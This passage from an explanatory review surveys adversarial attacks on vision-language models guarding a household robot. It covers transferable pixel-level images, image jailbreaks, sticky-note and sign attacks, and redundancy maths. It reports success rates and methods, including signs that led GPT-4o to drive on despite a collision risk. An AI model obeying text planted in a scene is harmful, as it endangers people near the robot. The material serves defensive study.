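| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 81.2 |

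IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the six older models and 66.7% on the five newer ones. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, it averaged 85.5% on the older six. Two competing attacks also did about ten points better on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs are probably easier than the rest.

Wang and colleagues' own attack, PRAF-Attack, dates from May 2026. It aligns the surrogates' intermediate layers as well as their final output, and it starts with a coarse version of the target before adding detail. With 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded in 69.2% of attempts on Claude 4.6, 76.5% on Claude 4.7, 70.2% on Gemini 3.1 and 60.8% on GPT-5.4. In a test with 100 pairs, leaving out the intermediate layers cut the rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. This suggests that the encoders have much in common in their intermediate layers.

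Different groups get similar results when they run the same attack on the same victim model. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 21.9% of attempts in Jia and colleagues' test, 23.0% in Wang and colleagues' and 23.4% in Yuan, Mao and colleagues' (2026, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). For M-Attack-V2, the rates were 38.3%, 36.9% and 37.9%. Xiaojun Jia co-wrote the first two papers, but Yuan and colleagues are a separate team, and the three groups did not use identical sets of surrogate models. The measurements therefore look reliable, and most of the difference between papers comes from the attacks. The best result against GPT-5.4 rose from about 23% with M-Attack, the 2025 method, to 67% with IAU-FOA.

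Attacks still succeed much more often when the images are prepared on several surrogate models. Yuan and colleagues prepared images on three CLIP models and succeeded in 44.5% of attempts on GPT-5.4, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. With one CLIP model, the rates fell to 6%, 14% and 23%, respectively. Using several surrogates is easy for an attacker because they are all free to download.

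### What a success rate means for the laptop

Raising the threshold lowers every rate sharply. Wang and colleagues recalculated PRAF-Attack's results at five thresholds, here in percent.

| Victim | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
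| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

The rates in every column underestimate the danger to the robot. At 0.9, an attack counts as a success only if the model describes the altered picture almost exactly as it describes the target, but the laptop loses its protection as soon as the model stops recognising it as something water can damage. If an attacker aims for a tray and the model identifies the laptop as a chessboard, the attempt counts as a failure in every column, yet the robot may still carry the cup over the keyboard.

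Other features of the test make the success rates too high. Wang and colleagues' instructions allow a high rating when one sentence contains extra information, so "a laptop and a tray on a counter" could count as a success even though the laptop's constraint would survive. The victim models also had to answer in 20 or 25 words, which may lead a model to leave out a laptop that it has recognised, whereas a robot prompts the model for a list of hazards. It is unclear whether these errors make the rates too high or too low overall, and only a test that counts missing constraints could settle it.

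The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget, which Zhao and colleagues varied in a test with 100 pairs. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 13% to 20% of attempts on the three GPT-6 models and in 57% on Grok 4.7. At 8/255, it succeeded in 44% to 51% on the GPT-6 models and in 98% on Grok. People told to look for altered images picked out 42% of those made at 16/255 and 27% of those made at 8/255, while wrongly flagging 2% and 7% of the untouched images, respectively. Someone looking for the stronger change would therefore often notice it, but usually nobody is checking the camera feed in a kitchen.

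### Do newer models resist better?

Following one attack across model versions separates changes in the models from changes in the attacks. OpenAI's newer models resist M-Attack-V2 better than GPT-4o does. The attack succeeded in 83.9% of attempts on GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' test, about 38% on GPT-5.4, and 25% to 32% on the three GPT-5.6 models. But GPT-5.5 was easier to fool than GPT-5.4.

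Models from the other developers show no such trend. Claude Opus 5 was slightly harder to fool than Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 67% of attempts on Claude 3.7 and 97% on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, although they used a different judge for the older model. Gemini 3.1 was harder to fool than Gemini 2.5, but the later Flash models were slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that updating a model does not guarantee better robustness, and the later results support this.

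New attacks also undo much of the defenders' progress. On the three GPT-5.6 models, IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 29% for M-Attack-V2. Commercial developers don't disclose their encoders or how they process images, so nobody outside OpenAI can say why its models are harder to fool or whether they will stay that way.

More reasoning does not help much. Yuan and colleagues tested three commercial models with and without extended reasoning, and their attack's success rate changed by less than three percentage points on each. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded in 98% of attempts on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. The model sometimes flagged a suspicious area, inspected it, and still described something close to the target. Like rewording the question, longer reasoning apparently does not restore what the encoder lost, so it gives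 a robot little protection against this type of attack.

Adversarial images transfer easily to most open models. IAU-FOA had an average success rate of 86.3% on six of them, including models with more than 70 billion parameters. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, which CORE, the mobile robot system described earlier, uses to write its safety rules. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on Gemma in 28.0% of attempts, compared with 57% to 87% on five other open models. The real rate may be lower, because four weak attacks that almost always failed elsewhere had success rates of 9% to 16% on Gemma, which suggests that the judge often rated its captions as similar by chance. It isn't clear why Gemma is more resistant. One result from one group's attacks is thin evidence, but it shows that a model's robustness can't be inferred from its size or general ability.

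These rates are each for a single victim model. They don't measure how often one image fools two models at once, which a later section covers.

### Images meant to change behaviour

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found almost no transfer of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse. Working with more than 40 open vision-language models, they optimised images to make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimised on, including several models at once, but had little or no effect on other models.

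Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images generally did not transfer, even when the victim had the same vision encoder or the same language model as the surrogate. They found partial transfer only between models with identical starting points and slightly different training data, and between different training stages of one model. They could improve transfer to a particular victim by preparing the image on many models very similar to it. Researchers have since reported some transfer of behaviour-changing images, so the finding applies to the methods of the time and does not prove that such transfer is impossible.

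The two bodies of evidence can both be right because the attacks have different goals, although both use altered images against models that the attacker can't inspect. In the captioning tests, the attacker wants the victim model to identify a laptop as a tray. Every competent model has learned to recognise ordinary photographs of trays, however it represents them internally, so the attacker only has to push the picture of the laptop toward something that all the models already recognise.

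A jailbreak image has no such natural counterpart, because no ordinary photograph makes a model give instructions for a weapon. The attacker has to find internal numbers that happen to trigger compliance in one particular language model, and there is no reason to expect another model to respond to them in the same way. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with internal numbers, described in the previous section, are consistent with this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis. The studies used different target models, optimisation goals and measures of success. A clean test would attack the same set of models with both kinds of attack.

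### Which of the two a missing constraint resembles

An adversarial image could remove the laptop's protection by making the model mistake the laptop for a tray. It could also make the model answer that nothing in the scene needs protection, even though it recognises the laptop. The captioning results suggest that attacks on what the model sees transfer well between models, while Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on how it behaves transfer badly.

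A missing constraint is mostly a perception problem, because an attacker can choose whether to change what the model perceives or make it omit hazards it has perceived, whichever is easier. In Brunke and colleagues' pipeline, an altered image can only affect perception, because GPT-4o receives CLIP's label and never the picture. When an LVLM reads the image directly, both routes are possible, but the attacker can usually get the same omission by changing perception. To make a model report no hazards, they can try to make it read the image as an empty counter. To halt the robot with an invented constraint, they can try to make it see a child's hand on the counter.

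A weak point in this argument is that the published attacks replace the subject of a whole picture with that of an unrelated photograph. If an attack made the model identify the kitchen as a beach, the robot's other software would fail to find the pan and the sink, and an engineer could program the robot to stop. A useful attack has to remove one object and leave the rest of the kitchen believable. The captioning results don't show whether that is easier, because the target image is so similar to the source, or harder, because the change has to be precise.

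Schaeffer and colleagues' findings are still somewhat reassuring about images that make a model ignore its safety instructions altogether, because such an image would probably not have the same effect on a second model from another developer. Using several models may therefore work better against images that change a model's behaviour than against images that change what it sees, and the second kind can remove a semantic constraint most easily.

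### Altered files and real cameras

All four attacks from 2026 change the pixels of a digital file, which the researchers send directly to the victim model. An intruder on the robot's connection to a remote server could do this, but someone who can only change the kitchen would have to print the altered picture and put it in front of the camera. The changes would then have to survive the printer, the lighting, the angle and the lens.

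Older experiments show that adversarial images can fool simpler models through a camera. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled an image classifier. Coarse changes made in a single step survived better than subtler ones refined over many steps. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) optimised patterns to work from many viewpoints and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. In both cases the researchers had full access to the classifier. An attacker who can't inspect the robot's model would need an image that survives the camera and also transfers to that model. The attacks of 2026 refine their images over many steps, so being photographed may weaken them more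 than it would weaken a coarse change.

Digital filters give a rough test of how fragile the images are. Jia and colleagues filtered the altered images before sending them to six commercial models, with 100 pairs per model. The average success rate of IAU-FOA was 85.5% without a filter and 80.3% after JPEG compression. It was 60.5% after a median filter, which removes fine detail by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Varying the brightness and colour during preparation may account for part of this robustness, since the unfiltered rate was only 67.5% without those variations. None of these filters imitate the changes in angle, distance and focus that a real camera introduces.

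A stronger filter can stop most of the attacks, but it also alters the image more. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then has a generative model clean it up. Zhao and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. At a mild setting, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 72%, 20% and 56% of attempts, respectively. At a strong setting, the attack succeeded in only 6% to 8%, but they note that the filter then comes close to generating a new image. For a robot, that could erase details it needs, such as the label on the bleach.

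The photographs in the main tests also differ from a robot's view. They come from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition, and Jia and colleagues shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels, as did Yuan and colleagues. However, when Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with chest X-rays and aerial photographs, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on the same three models in 73% to 97% of attempts.

Brunke and colleagues' pipeline also uses several photographs, so an attacker would have to make the laptop look like a tray in enough of them to change the label. Many LVLM systems query their model only once per task and lack this protection.

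## Misleading text in the scene, which many models read alike

An attacker with access to the kitchen may not need an adversarial image, because they could write "tray" on a sticky note and put it on the laptop. This is a *typographic attack*, which places misleading readable text in the scene or the image. It takes no computation or access to the robot's camera feed, and any second model that the robot consults can probably read the note too.

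*QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes two ways such text misleads a model. The model takes a *false label* as evidence about the scene, as when the note leads it to name the laptop "tray", and it follows a *written command*, such as "proceed", as if the robot's user had given it.

Whether a false label or a written command can mislead a robot depends on the robot's design. In Brunke and colleagues' pipeline, a false label can change the name that CLIP passes to GPT-4o, but a written command never reaches GPT-4o. An LVLM that reads the image directly is exposed to both.

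### Why the attacker needs no surrogate model

A printed word, unlike a pixel-level change, can work as an attack without the target model resembling a surrogate model that the attacker has access to. It exploits the ability to read, which models share because developers want them to understand signs, packages and documents.

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o plan a false answer to a question about a picture and choose where to place it in the scene. An image generator then drew the words in so that they looked natural. Averaged over six sets of questions, the text raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers from 15.8% to 33.8%, and the average rate for three open models from 26.0% to 56.6%. The scores for how natural the images looked are identical for all four models, so Cao and colleagues apparently showed them the same images. If so, the open models had no part in planning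 the text, yet it raised their error rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 18 for GPT-4o.

The attacker had to know the question. In a separate test on LLaVA, text misled the model most often when it fitted both the question and the picture, and least often when it fitted neither. This is a small obstacle to attacking a household robot, because anyone can guess that the robot has to recognise cups and laptops.

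In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on robots and found that attacks designed with full access to an open model's internals succeeded essentially as often as those designed through trial queries. They also used an adversarial patch with no readable text to attack LLaVA as it chose a rooftop for a drone to land on. The patch succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%.

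Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images rarely transfer between models, but this offers little reassurance about written commands, because any model that can read has learned what "proceed" means.

### How a written word reaches CLIP's score

Let *v* be CLIP's numbers for the image and $t_i$ its numbers for candidate name *i*. The probability that CLIP assigns to name *i* is

$$p(i)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(v,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

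where the sum runs over all the candidate names, and τ is a learned constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The note on the laptop raises the similarity between *v* and the numbers for "tray". If it raises it above the similarity for "laptop", the label changes.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how the written word gets into *v*. CLIP's image network keeps numbers for each image patch and a summary of the whole picture, which becomes *v* after the last layer. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from selected patches into the summary. Hufe and colleagues overlaid wrong object names on ordinary photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the written word from the summary at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low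 in the first half, then rose sharply, and exceeded 99% after the last layer in every model tested.

Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to patches containing text. A few heads in the second half of the network stood out, and the sharp rise came only after those heads. To test whether these heads cause the error, they changed how much attention the heads paid to the text patches. The attack weakened with less attention and grew stronger with more. The heads involved made up at most 10.1% of the total. The same pattern appeared in CLIP models ranging from small to very large, so a bigger CLIP would be a poor backup against a sticky note.

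### How often a false label works

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of everyday object, each next to a sticky note with one of 206 handwritten words, unrelated to the object. The control images are the same photographs with the writing covered in the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average compared with the control, and larger notes did more damage. Typed words inserted digitally lowered it by 36 points.

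A robot that chooses from a longer list of names can do no better than this if the list includes both the correct name and the written word, because each extra name is another possible wrong answer. But it can choose the written word only if that word is on the list.

Unlike the studies of pixel-level attacks, this one tests the effect of training data alone. Ten versions of the same network, each trained on a different collection of images, scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with misleading notes. One version scored 89%, while another, trained on a subset of the same collection, scored 71%. The subset contained the images that best matched their captions according to an OpenAI CLIP model, which itself scored 40%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this filtering appears to pass on the weakness. Two models from different developers can therefore fail alike because one was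 used to filter the other's training data.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested LVLMs by asking the same two-way question in words. Figures are percentages, except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, misleading note | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 (LLaVA's encoder) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
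| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

Larger language models usually reduce the damage from misleading text. The three LLaVA models have the same vision encoder, but the one with the largest language model lost only 14 points. However, Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters did worse than LLaVA with 34 billion. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted text better on its own, and found no clear gain. For written words, the language model seems to matter at least as much as the vision encoder, which mattered most for pixel-level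 attacks.

Gemma 3 27B, the model in CORE that resisted altered pixels unusually well, still chose the written word over the object in 18% of these photographs. A model's resistance to altered pixels therefore doesn't show that it will resist misleading text.

### Written commands and robots

Burbano and colleagues tested signs on three systems that use an LVLM to make decisions. One chooses a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing, another (DriveLM) chooses a car's next action, and the third (CloudTrack) helps a drone find a particular car. The researchers used a language model to propose texts, tried them on the target, and then tuned the sign's appearance. Each sign had to work on a set of images. The attacker needed no surrogate model, but needed trial queries and knowledge of the instructions the system gives its model.

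The paper's headline success rates are 95.5% for the car search, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. The car search figure doesn't match the paper's own results, which are 92.0% and 92.5% for the two models tested. UC Santa Cruz's account of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1% for landing. The drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photographs.

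Burbano and colleagues also report an average "transferability" above 70%, meaning that signs kept working on new images shown to the same model. They don't report whether a sign prepared for one model fools another. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model produced the attacker's answer. The first three rows come from the new images, and the last two from a small robot car whose path another vehicle blocked.

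| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Car search | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

On the new images, GPT-4o averaged 81% and InternVL 57%, so the 70% figure holds for GPT-4o but not for InternVL. InternVL also gave the attacker's answer fairly often even when the image contained no sign. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 points to its error rate.

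With the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation included the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but the model still chose to drive on because the sign indicated that this was safe. It perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign too much weight. A second model that also perceives the scene correctly would help only if it gave the sign less weight.

In early trials, GPT-4o ignored two handmade signs and still stopped for pedestrians. Signs with well-chosen words but an untuned appearance succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time in landing, 66.2% in driving and 86.5% in the car search. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so the people around the robot may not understand the sign.

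### Does better reading make a model safer?

GPT-4o lost fewer than three points in the SCAM test, yet it followed the signs next to the robot car about nine times in ten. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attacks' higher success rate against GPT-4o to the model's better text recognition. A model that reads well may recognise that a stray word on a sticky note is irrelevant, but it also understands a sign that relates to its task.

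The two tests also differ in how the text was chosen, as Westerhoff and colleagues used words unrelated to the object, while Burbano and colleagues searched for wording that worked. The car search used a false label rather than a command, and GPT-4o accepted it in 91% of cases. The model had to decide whether a car belonged to a particular police department, and the words on a car are normally good evidence of that. Reading text better seems to protect a model when an object's appearance is enough to answer the question, but to make it more vulnerable when text is the proper evidence or resembles a legitimate instruction.

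In the kitchen, a strong LVLM would therefore probably still recognise a laptop with a note on it. The bleach is harder to identify, because the label is the only visible clue to what is in the bottle. If someone replaced the label, a person and every model that can read would probably make the same mistake.

The newest model that Westerhoff, Cao, Burbano and their colleagues tested in these attack studies is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. Later models may be either more or less likely to follow text in a scene.

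*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well newer models read text without any attack. It used 300 images, each with two texts on top of each other, one in thin, sharp outlines and one in soft shading. Human readers got both texts completely right in 96% of the images. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text in 80% to nearly 100% of the images, but none read the shaded text in more than 1%, even with instructions explaining that there were two layers.

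When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished, and all six models read the shaded text in at least 94% of the images. In a vote on the full-sized image, the three companies' models would have agreed almost unanimously on an incomplete answer. Showing one of those models a smaller copy as well would have revealed the missing text, so for this weakness, varying the image helps more than varying the model. The researchers tested one style of lettering and none of the three companies' largest models. They did not test whether the missed text would change a decision.

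### A sticker that enters the robot's map

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested false labels on a simulated household robot from HomeRobot, an open benchmark in which a robot must find an object, pick it up and deliver it. They put a sticker with the requested object's name where the robot was likely to see it before the real object. The attack counted as successful if the robot picked up anything else, which happened in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of these the robot took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker.

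The 59 episodes come from a set of 1,199. Without any sticker, the robot never found the object in 860 episodes, failed to pick it up in 159, and failed on the way to the destination in 121. It failed only at the final placement in 49 and completed the task in 10. Iranmanesh and Liu kept those last 59 because the robot had found and carried the object, so they could attribute a wrong pick to the sticker. This strengthens the causal claim, but the result applies only to the few tasks that the robot completed or nearly completed. For similar scenes, the 67.8% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

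The robot stored each label in a 3D map and did not check it again. In several episodes it saw the sticker, moved on, and later returned to pick it up because of the stored label.

The robot's original detector, DETIC, is strong evidence for the value of diverse sources. Iranmanesh and Liu state that DETIC is not susceptible to written words because it does not match images and texts in a shared space as CLIP does. They added CLIP to the robot themselves to represent newer designs. DETIC still located the objects, but CLIP's label replaced DETIC's whenever CLIP's score passed a threshold. They report that text also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation robot that uses CLIP, but give no success rate for that attack.

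A detector that does not read text in the scene cannot be misled by it, so it could be a better backup than a second LVLM. But the claim about DETIC rests on reasoning, because Iranmanesh and Liu report no test of the stickers on the unmodified robot. Azuma and Matsui (2023) found in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* that text misled RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP. DETIC also uses CLIP's text embeddings for the category names, but its image network learned mainly from photographs labelled with categories. That training probably did little to link the written word "cup" with cups, so the claim is plausible but still needs testing.

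The modified robot used DETIC, which probably could not read text, but its rule for combining labels discarded DETIC's answer. If the robot had stopped whenever the two labels disagreed, it might have caught many of the stickers. It would also have stopped whenever DETIC failed to recognise an object, which could be often. A source that ignores text also cannot tell bleach from any other bottle of the same shape, and neither can lidar, which does not register print.

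### What the defences achieve

Azuma and Matsui's defence, Defense-Prefix, leaves CLIP unchanged. It puts one trained artificial word before every candidate name, so that the name still matches pictures of the object but matches pictures of the written word less well. On photographs of real objects with misleading labels, CLIP's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, so it still got more than a third of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 44.2% on images with digitally added words and fell by less than one percentage point on ordinary images.

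Dyslexify switches off the attention heads that carry text into CLIP's summary of the image. It needs no retraining. On one set of images, it raised accuracy by up to 22 points when misleading words were present and lowered it by less than one point when they were absent. On other attack images the gain reached 31 points, and the largest loss on ordinary images was 1.7 points. But the model becomes worse at reading true labels. Hufe and colleagues recommend it where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading, as it does for the laptop but not for the bleach.

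Dyslexify changes only the summary, so it may not protect the many LVLMs that use the numbers for the individual patches instead. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the vision encoders of several LVLMs substantially improved their answers to questions about images with misleading text. Since Westerhoff and colleagues' attempt to swap encoders failed, repairing an encoder in place may work better than replacing it.

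None of these methods is designed to stop a model from following a command that it has read correctly. UC Santa Cruz says the team plans to authenticate written instructions as one defence. Burbano and colleagues warn that authentication works only where the robot knows whom to trust, such as in a household. A kitchen robot could accept instructions only through its owner's app or voice and never treat text in the scene as instructions. That would deal with most written commands, but it would not detect a false label on the bleach.

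Iranmanesh and Liu propose three changes to the robot's software, none of which they tested. The robot could confirm a label from several angles before storing it, classify the object again just before grasping it, or require a second check whenever an object's image contains printed text. A sticker that is legible from several angles would pass the first check. Classifying the object again would probably give the same wrong answer, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object. Checking for printed text looks more promising, especially if the second check uses a source that does not process text. But kitchens are full of printed packaging, so the robot would need this check often, and for many packages only the text shows what is inside.

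## Shared blind spots and how to calculate with them

Most of the success rates so far describe one model at a time, but a defender needs to know how often one image or sticky note deceives several. A *shared blind spot* is an input on which several constraint sources fail together. The *joint success rate* of an attack on a group of sources is the share of attack inputs that deceive all of them at once. If the robot enforces every reported constraint, the joint success rate is how often an attack removes the laptop's protection.

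### What multiplication assumes

The obvious shortcut is to multiply. In Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' test on ordinary images with a plain prompt, GPT-6 missed 2.5% of hazards and Claude Fable 5.1 missed 6.3%. The product is 0.16%, or about one hazard in 600. But for any two sources A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

The last factor is B's failure rate on the inputs that A got wrong. Multiplying the published rates uses B's overall failure rate instead, which is correct only if B is equally likely to fail whether or not A fails. The joint rate would be 2.5%, 16 times the product, if Fable 5.1 missed every hazard that GPT-6 missed, and zero if the two models never missed the same hazard. Both cases are consistent with the published rates.

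### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people write separate programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method depends on the programmers making different mistakes. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply.

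Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases.

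Of the 27 programs, six never failed, another 17 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. Yet on some cases, eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, even at the highest failure rates these figures allow, the chance of any such case among the million would have been less than one in ten billion. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-systems engineers, quotes the paper's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

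The programmers were students who all worked on one problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which may help explain the effect.

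### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen when the programmers have no contact with each other. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a version fails on input *x*, if it is picked at random from all the versions programmers might have written. An easy input has θ close to 0, while a hard one might have θ = 0.5.

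Now pick two versions separately. On a fixed input *x*, the second pick does not depend on the first, so both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². To get the overall rate, average this over the inputs that occur in use, writing E for the average:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E\big[\theta(X)^2\big] = \big(E\,\theta(X)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\theta(X)$$

The second step rearranges the definition of variance, $\operatorname{Var}\theta = E[\theta^2]-(E\,\theta)^2$. The term $(E\,\theta)^2$ is the product of the two failure rates, which would be the joint failure rate if the failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that once inputs differ in difficulty, the failures of the versions cannot be independent.

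Suppose that nine kitchen scenes in ten are easy, and a randomly chosen model misses the hazard in 2% of them. In the tenth scene, a tea towel half covers the laptop, and a random model misses the hazard half the time. Each model then misses 6.8% of hazards overall. Multiplying the miss rates of two models gives a joint rate of 0.46%, but calculating the joint rate for each scene and then averaging gives 2.5%. When the first model misses a hazard, the second misses it too in 37% of cases. If failures were independent, a third model would cut the joint rate to about a fifteenth, but here it only halves it, to 1.25%. Additional models reduce the miss rate by the largest factor in the easy scenes, where one model was already good enough.

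In the journal version, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) also give a condition under which several software versions are better than one, so redundancy is not automatically an improvement.

### Different designs

Eckhardt and Lee treat all versions as products of the same process. Littlewood and Miller extended their model to versions that come from deliberately different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own difficulty function, and two versions, one from method A and one from method B, fail together with probability

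$$E\big[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)\big] = E\,\theta_A(X)\;E\,\theta_B(X) + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)\big)$$

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

A model that reads text and a detector that ignores it might be such a pair. In an invented example, half the scenes contain a bottle that only its label identifies, and the other half contain an object with a misleading note on it. The reading model fails in 5% of the bottle scenes and 60% of the note scenes, and the detector has the opposite rates. Each source fails in 32.5% of all scenes. Multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 10.6%, but the actual rate is 3% because at least one source is reliable in every scene. A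 backup should therefore fail in different scenes from the main source, and choosing a model from a different developer does not guarantee that.

Both formulas describe averages over many possible pairs. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that these averages do not predict the reliability of a specific pair, such as the one a robot carries. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe each program by its failure set, which is all the inputs it handles wrongly. For two particular models, the shared blind spots are the overlap of their failure sets, and the joint failure rate is the probability that an input falls into that overlap. The only way to find this rate is to run both models on the same inputs and count how often both fail.

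### Correlated errors on ordinary inputs

Researchers have done this counting for language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Two models may fail on the same questions, and when they do, they may also choose the same wrong answer. Choosing the same wrong answer is worse for the robot, because software can detect the disagreement when two models fail differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one public collection of test results and 71 on another, and tests 20 models on résumés. Pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so on 97% of the questions both missed, probably because one was developed from the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions, and the researchers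 knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An engineer who combined them for diversity would have gotten nearly the same mistakes from both. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models, and used the correlations to sort models into families. These families would also be a sensible basis for choosing a backup model from a different family than the main one.

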